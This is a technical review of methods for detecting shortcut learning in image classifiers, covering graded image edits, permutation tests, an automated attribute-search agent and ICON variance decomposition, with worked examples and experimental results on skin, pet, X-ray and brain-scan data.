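In the two-pixel example, an editor trained on realistic images might brighten (1, 2) to (2, 4) in ten equal steps. The classifier score 3x₁ + x₂ rises from 5 to 10, or 0.5 per step. Brightness rises by 0.3 per step, so the score rises by 0.5/0.3 = 5/3 per unit of brightness along the realistic images. An editor that brightened both pixels equally, to (2.5, 3.5), would raise the score by 0.6 per step, or 2 per unit of brightness. With twenty steps, both increases per step would halve. The increase per step therefore depends on the editor's path and the number of steps.

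### The permutation test

Noise in the outputs can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. They call a response significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled lists have a score as extreme as the real one.

For eleven outputs that rise evenly from 0 to 1, the score is 0.1, while the shuffled lists average about 0.24 because neighbouring values no longer resemble each other. A smooth response therefore scores lower than its shuffled versions. The paper's supplement shows that the test also detects waves and parabolas, which a correlation coefficient can miss. An output that alternates between two values at every step needs a different formula, because half the difference between the next and previous outputs is zero everywhere except at the ends.

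The test is sensitive to the order of the outputs but not to how much they change overall. Eleven outputs that rise evenly from 0.500 to 0.501 pass as easily as eleven that rise evenly from 0 to 1.

### Cats and dogs with biased fur colour

To test the method on classifiers with a known shortcut, Penzel and Denzler sorted photographs of cats and dogs by fur colour, using a model that answers questions about images. They trained one network on all the photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The two biased networks were 93% to 94% accurate on test images with the same pairing of colour and species as in training, but only 46% to 48% accurate when the pairing was reversed, which shows that they had learned to use fur colour.

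Darkening the light-furred dog's fur changed the predictions of both biased networks but not the unbiased network's prediction. The scores were much closer together, at 0.0109 for the network trained on dark cats, 0.0110 for the one trained on dark dogs and 0.0099 for the unbiased network.

If these scores come from the 92 edits described above, a single complete switch from 0 to 1 would give about 1/92, or 0.0109, which matches the biased networks. The unbiased network's probability of "cat" stayed below 0.5. If it had risen to 0.5 without ever falling, the score would be about 0.0054, or at most 0.0082 with large jumps at the ends. Its score of 0.0099 therefore means that the output also fell along the way. The score alone doesn't show whether this was a real response to intermediate shades of fur or the result of irregularities between edits. The difference between the first and last outputs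 would have separated the three networks more clearly.

Averages over many test images separated the networks better.

| Edit | Unbiased network | Trained on dark cats, light dogs | Trained on light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cats made lighter | 0.0015 | 0.0047 | 0.0031 |
| Light cats made darker | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Light dogs made darker | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| Dark dogs made lighter | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |

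The biased networks scored about two to four times as high as the unbiased one in every group. All the scores were higher for ten light dogs and ten dark cats whose edits the researchers had checked by eye, but the biased networks scored only 1.4 to 1.9 times as high as the unbiased one. Failed edits may have lowered the averages in the full test, because a classifier cannot respond to a change in fur colour that the editor did not make.

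### Coloured patches on skin images

Blending a patch into a photograph can also produce a graded series, without a diffusion model. In a public archive of skin images, some photographs of harmless moles (nevi) show large coloured patches beside the mole, so a classifier can learn to associate the patches with harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler trained four networks on data in which half the nevi had such patches, and four of the same designs on data without patches. They then took ten photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and five patches for each, and blended the patches in at opacities increasing from 0 to 1.

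The table compares the scores with the accuracy that each biased network lost when the test set contained no patches.

| Network | Score, trained without patches | Score, trained with patches | Accuracy lost by the biased network (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 6.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 6.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 8.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 4.0 |

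On average, adding a patch changed the prediction of the three biased convolutional networks from melanoma to nevus. The transformer, ViT-B/16, had the lowest score and the smallest accuracy loss of the biased networks, and its average prediction did not change. The two measures agree, but the unbiased networks' accuracy also differed by up to 3 points between the test sets, so some of the accuracy loss may have another cause.

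This experiment is better controlled than the one with fur because opacity is well defined, every image goes through the same steps, and the blending leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

### Grey hair during training

Penzel and Denzler also followed the score during training. They trained eight network designs to label celebrities in photographs as young or old, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. After each of 100 rounds of training, they measured how each network responded as the editor turned one young person's hair grey.

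The pretrained version had the higher average score for all eight designs. The gap was largest for DenseNet121, which averaged 0.032 with pretraining and 0.003 without. Greying the hair changed the pretrained DenseNet121's prediction at 86 of 101 checkpoints, compared with 5 for the version trained from random weights. The pretrained version's score also rose and fell sharply late in training, even though it classified the original photograph correctly throughout. A measurement on the final network may therefore depend on when training stopped.

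Results from one person did not carry over to another. For a second young person, with blond hair and visible make-up, almost all the scores were close to zero. Penzel and Denzler suggest that make-up or another attribute associated with youth outweighed hair colour in that photograph. Saturation could also explain the scores if the networks were nearly certain that the person was young.

A significant result in the permutation test doesn't show that a network has learned to use an attribute. In the same experiment, four of the eight designs that started from random weights had significant results at all 101 checkpoints, according to the supplement. The first checkpoint came before any training, when the networks could not have learned anything about hair. Their outputs probably changed smoothly because the edited photographs did.

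### Toys on a turntable

For a test with real photographs, Penzel and Denzler placed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed each through a full rotation. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare every photograph with ten descriptions of each animal.

CLIP matched the toy stegosaurus to its descriptions most strongly when the toy stood side-on and least strongly when it faced towards or away from the camera. The giraffe matched best when its head was in profile. CLIP still identified the correct animal at every angle.

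The property gradient detects the classifier's response to orientation. Comparing only the first and last photographs would show almost no response, because a full turn ends where it began. In a further test with a computer model of a frog, the score was about 0.0016 per degree for the two rotations that turned the frog upside down and 0.00095 for the one that kept it upright. The scores can be given per degree because the researchers knew the angle of every image.

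### Predicting whether an edit changes the output

Penzel and Denzler compared how well their score and six pixel attribution methods predict whether an edit changes the classifier's output. One of the six, DeepLIFT, scores pixels by comparing a network's activations with those for a reference input.

The researchers could not read the answer to this question directly from a heatmap, so they made one before the edit and one after it, and used the mean squared difference between the two as the score. For every method, including their own, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. For skin images, it gives the range across the four network designs.

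| Method | Unbiased cat–dog network | Trained on dark cats | Trained on dark dogs | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property gradient | 86.1 | 84.3 | 82.2 | 92.9–95.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.7 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 78.0–80.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 73.8–78.6 |
| Occlusion | 84.7 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 74.9–78.8 |
| LIME | 84.7 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 73.9–76.1 |
| SHAP | 84.7 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 72.8–75.9 |
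| DeepLIFT | 84.8 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 74.9–77.5 |

The property gradient did best in every comparison, but it had a large advantage because it is calculated from the same outputs whose change it is meant to predict. If the question is whether the predicted class differs between the first and last image, comparing those two predictions would always give the right answer. The property gradient does worse than that because it ignores the decision boundary. It gives a higher score when the output rises from 0.01 to 0.49 than when it rises from 0.45 to 0.55, but only the second rise changes the predicted class.

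The heatmaps were also used for a purpose they weren't designed for. Darkening a dog's fur can change a heatmap without changing the prediction, and a heatmap can keep highlighting the dog's head while the prediction changes from dog to cat.

Choosing the best threshold for each method treats them equally but can make a useless score look good. On the unbiased network, the six heatmap methods scored within 0.2 points of each other. Predicting "no change" for nearly every image would give them all about the same result if about 85% of the network's predictions stayed the same. The property gradient's lead on this network was only about 1.3 points.

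Penzel and Denzler present their method as a complement to heatmaps. A harder test of the score would be to compute it from the weak edits only, set the threshold on separate images, and then predict whether the strong edits change the class.

### Guidance scale is not a unit of colour

The score treats each step in the series as an equal change in the attribute. For fur colour, the steps are equal changes in the guidance scale, but the supplement shows that the same settings darken one animal's fur earlier in the series than another's.

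Uneven editing steps hardly affect the score if the output only rises or only falls, because the score then depends mainly on the total change. But they do affect the shape of the response curve, so a sudden jump in the output may mean either that the classifier has a threshold for dark fur or that the editor abruptly turned the fur black.

The number of steps matters more. Raising the guidance scale by 0.3 at a time instead of 0.15 would roughly double the score for a steady response. Comparisons between attributes are also hard to interpret. On the light-furred dog, all three networks had scores at least ten times as high for fur colour as for background brightness, but the two edits may not have been equally strong.

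Recent tests give further reason for caution about how much an image editor changes. *Equal Dose, Different Coverage* (Liu, 2026) used instructions that described an airbrush spraying at a given rate for a given time. With one editor, tripling the time hardly changed the painted area unless the instruction also contained words about size. Even when the instruction stated the percentage of the canvas to cover, the painted area varied less than it should have. The tests gave amounts in words instead of changing the guidance scale, so they are only indirect evidence about the fur edits.

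*FlowSlider* (2026) uses two checks that could help to reject a bad series. The first is the share of consecutive pairs in which the later image matches the instruction at least as well and is at least as far from the original. The second looks at three consecutive images, with d as a measure of visual distance, and computes

(d(1, 2) + d(2, 3) − d(1, 3)) / d(1, 3).

This is zero if the second image lies directly between the other two and grows if the series makes a detour. But distances of 1 and 9 along a straight line also give zero, so a series can pass both checks with very uneven steps. *SliderEdit++* (2026) provides a benchmark for graded edits, with attributes such as colour saturation, smile intensity and time of day.

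A more direct solution is to measure the attribute in every edited image. If the average brightness of the fur rises by 2 grey levels in a step and the output rises by 0.01, the response is 0.005 per grey level. This would make scores comparable between images, but it requires an attribute function after all. A simple measurement or human ratings would be enough, because the function would not need a gradient.

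### Edits that change something else

The editor can also change the wrong part of the image. Penzel and Denzler prompted it to darken or brighten the background and keep the fur unchanged. In one failed series, the animal changed but the background hardly did. In another, both the background and the whole animal changed. For the test on twenty animals, they therefore rescaled the pixels near the edges of the photograph instead of using the editor to change the background. This rescaling may still have affected some animals, and the strongest edits led the unbiased network to label some dogs as cats.

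Some side effects of editing are hard to see. The fur editor builds on InstructPix2Pix, an earlier editor. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) used InstructPix2Pix's guidance scale as a slider and found that it caused more unrequested changes in local texture and colour than the other editing methods tested. Strong edits can also introduce visible faults. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), one method's image quality collapsed as it approached a 100% success rate at changing predictions, and the smiling faces it produced had glowing teeth. Penzel and Denzler stopped the hair series at a scale of 9.75 because higher values produced artefacts.

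Edits can still reveal a shortcut that ordinary accuracy tests miss. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, increasing the correlation between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray beam from one classifier to the next. Editing the images to reverse the beam direction changed 11% of predictions for the classifier without the built-in correlation and 47% for the one with the strongest. The AUC, a standard measure of performance, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images for all ten.

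The 11% could include side effects of the edit as well as the classifier's reliance on beam direction. In a separate test of Xing and colleagues' editor, another classifier's prediction about the fluid matched the original label for 73% of images after an edit to the beam direction and 83% after an edit to the patient's age. Some edits to the beam direction may therefore have changed the apparent amount of fluid, which should change the prediction.

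A placebo edit can help to separate these effects. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compares the change in log-odds after editing a suspected shortcut with the change after a similar but irrelevant edit, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. For fur colour, the placebo could be an instruction to rework the fur without changing its colour. This comparison would be more informative than shuffling the outputs, because the placebo images would contain many of the same side effects.

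### Searching for the attribute automatically

An analyst using graded edits has to name the attribute first, and may never think of the one that matters. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, give this task to an AI agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It works in a loop:

1. The agent looks at the images that receive the highest scores for a class and proposes attributes that may explain them.
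2. It writes programs that generate or edit images to test these proposals, and reads the classifier's scores.
3. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right.
4. An image generator produces these images. If the two sets of scores are not far enough apart, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again.

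For example, the agent first concluded that a classifier gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. In the test images, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so the agent changed its explanation. It usually stopped after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers with known dependencies of 18 types. Each combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers the object's score if the attribute is missing. One gives birds a lower score if they are not on a beach. The agent's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores better than those from three simpler automated methods, and their predictions improved with more rounds of revision. For strong dependencies, a language model acting as judge preferred the agent's description to a rival's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest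 advantage given that 50% would mean no preference.

Combinations of attributes were harder for the agent to find. When a classifier required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either attribute alone was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A version without the revision step never found both.

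The agent also examined two widely used models. It concluded that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. New generated images supported both conclusions. But pictures of teachers inside and outside classrooms may also differ in the teacher's pose, clothing or size in the frame. Editing the background of the same picture step by step would be a stricter test, if the editor did not change the teacher.

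The agent did worse on dependencies that are rare in real life, such as a detector that gives aprons a higher score when men wear them. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limit the explanations it generates. A newer language model might do better, but an agent that proposes only plausible attributes could still miss a strange shortcut.

Alavi relies less on such expectations because it starts from the classifier's mistakes. The procedure compares captions of images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about with captions of those it classifies correctly with the most confidence, and turns the differences into candidate attributes. It tests each candidate with edits and placebos, then retrains the classifier to ignore those that affect its predictions. With automatically generated edits, the procedure did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks.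 Exact edits, made with operations already known to suit each benchmark, worked better than automatic ones.

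## Artefacts in skin images and the problem of correlated attributes

A search for shortcuts can produce a long list of attributes, but they rarely vary independently. Larger skin lesions may also be darker, for example. In ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, *ICON decomposition* reports a correlation of 0.18 between melanoma and the presence of a ruler in the image. A measure that scores attributes one at a time can credit one attribute with the influence of another.

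In the two-pixel example, f = 3x₁ + x₂, the concept gradient of brightness is 2 when we compute it separately and 1 when we compute it jointly with the left pixel, so half of the separate value comes from the left pixel. The difference is larger for the classifier 5x₁. Its score doesn't depend on the right pixel, so brightness has no effect once the left pixel is fixed, but brightness still has a concept gradient of 2.5 and an alignment score of 0.5 when we compute them separately.

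### Correlated images and overlapping gradients

These errors come from overlap between the attributes' gradients. The gradients of brightness and the left pixel, (1, 1) and (1, 0), form a 45-degree angle in every image. Correlation, in contrast, depends on the set of images. The left and right pixels have perpendicular gradients, but they are perfectly correlated if x₂ = 2x₁ in every image in the set.

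Correlations between attributes in the training images affect what the classifier learns. If x₂ = 2x₁ in every training image, the classifiers 3x₁ + x₂, 5x₁ and 2.5x₂ produce identical scores on those images, so the data cannot determine which one the network learns. The network may therefore learn a shortcut, which a good measure should detect. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss it because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, validation and test images often contain the same correlations as the training images.

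Correlated attributes in the audit images, which are used to measure the finished classifier, can change the measurement but not the classifier. If the pixels vary independently across the images, the score 5x₁ has a correlation of 0 with the right pixel, x₂. If x₂ = 2x₁ in every image, the correlation is 1, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the right pixel. The concept gradient for the right pixel is 0 in both cases.

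### Comparing images with the same diagnosis

An attribute can also correlate with a classifier's output only because both correlate with the correct diagnosis. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues therefore tested whether the output still varies with an attribute among images with the same label (*Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, 2021). In their simplest test, they subtract the class average from both the attribute and the output, then square the correlation between the remainders. They call the result significant if it exceeds 99% of the values they get after shuffling the data. Two other tests can detect non-linear dependence.

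The melanoma classifiers appeared to use a lesion's asymmetry and border, but not the colour score that dermatologists use. They also appeared to use the patient's age and skin colour, as well as coloured patches, which Penzel and Denzler later blended into photographs of melanoma.

As a check, Reimers and colleagues tested four attributes that should be nearly useless for diagnosis, such as the angle of the lesion in the frame. Of 276 results, 17 (about 6%) were significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance at a 1% threshold. Six of the 17 were for the image's identification number in one group of networks. The simple correlation test produced only one of the 17, so its positive results are more trustworthy than those of the other two tests.

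Accounting for the diagnosis doesn't separate attributes from each other. Reimers and colleagues note that the length of a lesion's border also contains information about its area. A classifier that used only area could therefore appear to use border length.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition*, by Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, presents ICON, a method that considers all the attributes together. It needs only the activations and a measured value of each attribute for every audit image, not gradients or attribute functions, so it can include attributes with no formula, such as a patient's income. For each layer, ICON divides the variance of the activations among the attributes, the outcome (the correct label or value) and an unexplained remainder. These shares add up to 1.

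ICON begins with partial least squares, which finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the attributes that have the largest possible covariance, with each list of weights scaled to length 1. It then subtracts what the two sums account for and repeats the search on the remainder. The search stops when a new pair of sums explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and attributes.

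Suppose an audit covers lesion size and darkness, which have a correlation of 0.6, and a layer has two activations. The first activation equals size, and the second is unrelated to both attributes. ICON first standardises every quantity to a variance of 1. For simplicity, we leave out the outcome. Only the first activation varies with the attributes, so it gets all the activation weight. Its covariances with size and darkness are 1 and 0.6, which give weights of 0.86 and 0.51 after scaling.

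ICON then divides the variance using sequential sums of squares. It adds the attributes to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest squared weight, and assigns each only the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. Size comes first and explains all of the variance in the first activation, leaving none for darkness. That activation accounts for half of the layer's variance, so the shares are 0.5 for size, 0 for darkness and 0.5 unexplained. A separate regression on darkness would have explained 0.6², or 36%, of the first activation's variance and therefore 18% of the layer's.

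We can also apply ICON to the output of the two-pixel classifier. If the pixels vary independently and by equal amounts, the left pixel alone explains 90% of the variance of f and brightness alone explains 80%, the same as their alignment scores. The left pixel comes first, so it gets a share of 0.9 and brightness gets the remaining 0.1. If x₂ = 2x₁ in every image, either attribute alone explains all the variance, and whichever happens to come first gets the full share.

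### Simulated images with known causes

To test whether these shares are correct, Rane and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes from causes they had specified. Of 100 attributes, 15 influenced the images, and 60 of the other 85 were correlated with one that did. The researchers trained 90 networks and audited each with 500 images and 30 attributes. They calculated the true shares from how much each layer's activations changed when an attribute changed in the simulation.

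The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares. If the true shares are 0.7 and 0.3, an estimate of 0.5 and 0.5 has an error of 0.2.

| Layer | Error of ICON | Error of the best rival | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 | Variance each attribute explains alone |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 | Variance lost when an attribute is left out |
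| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 | Variance lost when an attribute is left out |

ICON was clearly better in the hidden layers but not at the output, which is a single number that ordinary regression handles well. Its main advantage was rejecting irrelevant attributes. As their correlation with a relevant attribute rose from 0 to 0.6, ICON's scores for them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. The scores from linear probes, which measure how well a linear model can predict an attribute from a layer, grew by a factor of 8 to 12.

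The simulation suits ICON in two ways. First, the true answers are shares of variance, which probes and concept vectors don't estimate, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the 15 attributes that influenced the images varied independently of each other, so whenever two attributes were correlated, at least one was irrelevant, and giving the shared variance to the stronger one was usually right. The simulation doesn't test cases where two correlated attributes both influence the classifier, as lesion size and darkness might.

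### A microscope lens that the network never saw

For a test on real photographs, Rane and colleagues inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They trained ten networks, with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, and measured each network's reliance on the lens by comparing its accuracy on test images with and without it. The difference in accuracy rose from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with 10% to 7.0 points for the one trained with 90%. Across the ten networks, the share ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. These shares leave out the unexplained remainder and divide the rest among nine artefacts and nine diagnoses.

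The researchers then audited the network trained only on images without the lens, using sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1%. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, reaching 12%. Scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high but fluctuated, consistent with the known instability of these vectors.

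A second test used a network that had learned to use the lens but had been trained without timestamps. As the correlation between timestamp and lens in the audit images rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the share ICON gave the timestamp again stayed below 1%. Ordinary concept vectors gave it between 0.5% and 11%, and concept vectors based on the difference between mean activations gave it about 9% throughout. An even split among the 18 items would give each about 5.6%, so the rival methods sometimes gave an above-average share to an artefact that was absent from the network's training.

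Both tests assume that the correct answer is zero. A network that has never seen a lens can't have learned that lenses predict melanoma, but its output might still change when one appears. The concept vectors' scores ignore the size of a response, so some of them could reflect a real one, even if it is tiny. Blending the lens into photographs at increasing opacity, as Penzel and Denzler did with coloured patches, would show how strongly the lens affects this network's output.

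The layer-by-layer results help to distinguish what a network encodes from what it uses. The early layers encoded the lens both in the network trained without it and in one trained with it in 40% of melanoma images. The lens had largely disappeared by the fourth layer before the output in the first network, but its share stayed large all the way to the output in the second. An auditor who examined only an early layer could have concluded that both networks had learned the shortcut.

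The unexplained share of the variance was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of these two networks. At the output, it was about 55% for the network without the shortcut and 42% for the one with it. The unexplained variance could come from unlisted attributes, such as lesion size, or from listed attributes that the layer encodes non-linearly, and ICON can't distinguish between the two.

### Sex as a shortcut in brain scans

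Rane and colleagues also audited a network for identifying binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used ICON to test 30 attributes, including health, income and scanner settings. Sex accounted for about 40% of the variance of the output, and whether a person was a binge drinker explained almost no additional variance. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave substantial scores to body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking itself.

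To check this result, the researchers trained another network on a similar number of people, chosen so that sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was only 53.3%, which removed about two thirds of the original network's advantage over chance. In the original data, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both sexes and both drinking groups were equally common, predicting binge drinking from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original network.

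The check supports sex as the explanation, although it tests a new network, not the original. A scan doesn't show a person's recorded sex, so a network must respond to some difference in anatomy, and ICON doesn't identify which. The remaining 3.3 points above chance could reflect a weak sign of drinking or another correlated attribute.

A second network estimated people's age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to actual age and left 22% unexplained. Employment status had the second-highest linear probe score, after age. This is probably a false alarm, because older people are more often retired, so any good estimate of age helps to predict employment.

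Rane and colleagues tested eight attributes by combining the five that each method ranked highest, excluding age. For six of them, they could build test sets in which the attribute no longer correlated with age. The network's average error changed by at most 0.069 years, and no change was significant. They also used a more sensitive test for any dependence between the output and each attribute after accounting for age and the other seven attributes. It detected dependence on the scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three. ICON's shares for these were only 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.1%, so the effects on which the test and ICON agree are very weak.

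### Why a large share can mean little influence

A hidden layer's variance measures how much its activations differ between images, but not how later layers use those differences. If the hidden layer consists of the two pixels, ICON gives it the same shares whether the output is 3x₁ + x₂ or just x₂. Only the output, or the trend towards it, provides evidence that the network uses those differences.

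*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, without errors. In the last hidden layer, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%. The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), which also showed that a much smaller change in the activations could reverse the network's answer about the complicated property than about the simple one. A measure of sensitivity per unit of distance in the layer could therefore rank the two properties in the opposite order to a measure of variance.

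The same paper reports a similar problem with images. Networks learned to classify objects' colour, texture and shape, each through a separate output. In the last layer that still had a spatial grid, colour explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks and shape explained the most in ResNets. An auditor who relied on variance might conclude that the two designs use different attributes, although both had learned to classify all three.

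At the output, the main difficulty is dividing variance that several attributes could explain. Suppose the score is 0.6 times lesion size plus 0.5 times darkness, and the two again have a correlation of 0.6. Size comes first and gets 84% of the variance, which leaves 16% for darkness. Swapping the weights swaps the shares, so a small difference between networks, or between samples of audit images, can reverse the result. Rane and colleagues present this rule as a convention that reduces false alarms, and acknowledge that the data can't determine the correct split.

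ICON also accounts only for attributes on the list. If the classifier used size alone but the audit included only darkness, ICON would attribute 36% of the output's variance to darkness. The analyst could tell from the unexplained 64% that something was missing, but not that the 36% was wrong.

### Which criticisms apply to gradients and edits

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with probes, concept vectors and standard regression scores. They didn't test the alignment score, the concept gradient or step-by-step editing, and their criticisms only partly apply to those three methods.

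If an attribute has a formula, correlation in the audit images can't affect its gradient. Jin and colleagues' alignment score for tumour extent in one scan doesn't depend on the other scans in the test set, although the average over the set could change. The same is true of a concept gradient that uses a formula.

Trained attribute functions are more vulnerable because they can learn a correlated attribute instead of the intended one. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this with linear detectors for 148 kinds of object. For "horse", for example, they trained a detector, collected pictures without horses that it wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second detector on those pictures in place of the real horses. Although trained without any examples of the original objects, the second detectors recognised them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared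 with 81% for the first detectors and 50% for chance.

The directions of the paired detectors had an average cosine of 0.62. This figure probably overstates how much an ordinary detector relies on correlated attributes, because the first detector had selected the pictures for the second. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) is more reassuring, since its probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. Both studies used linear detectors. Bai and colleagues' attribute models are non-linear, but more flexible models can also learn the wrong attribute.

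The criticism of one-at-a-time scores applies to alignment scores and concept gradients when they are computed separately for each attribute, as in the example of brightness and the left pixel. Bai and colleagues describe joint computation, which failed their bird test, as a way to account for correlations between attributes, but more precisely it accounts for overlap between the attributes' gradients. It doesn't use the correlation between attributes across images, so it can't correct an attribute model that has learned darkness instead of size.

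Editing images avoids this problem if the edit changes only the intended attribute. Blending in a coloured patch does this, but an image generator may change other attributes too.

Rane and colleagues also object that existing methods don't show how much the listed attributes leave unexplained. This is true of the concept gradient and the property gradient, but the joint alignment score does have a remainder, which was 88% for the three tumour attributes. This remainder isn't comparable with ICON's unexplained share. It consists of sensitivity in the classifier, including sensitivity to changes that never occur, while ICON's share consists of differences between real images, including those that later layers discard. In the three-pixel classifier with a black background pixel, changing the weight k alters the alignment score for brightness but not ICON's result.

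Their last objection is that scores from different layers aren't comparable. ICON's shares add up to 1 in every layer, but they still depend on how the layer represents the image. Standardising gives each activation equal weight, so ten copies of an activation count ten times as much as one. The choice of layer also affects the alignment score and the concept gradient, but not step-by-step editing.
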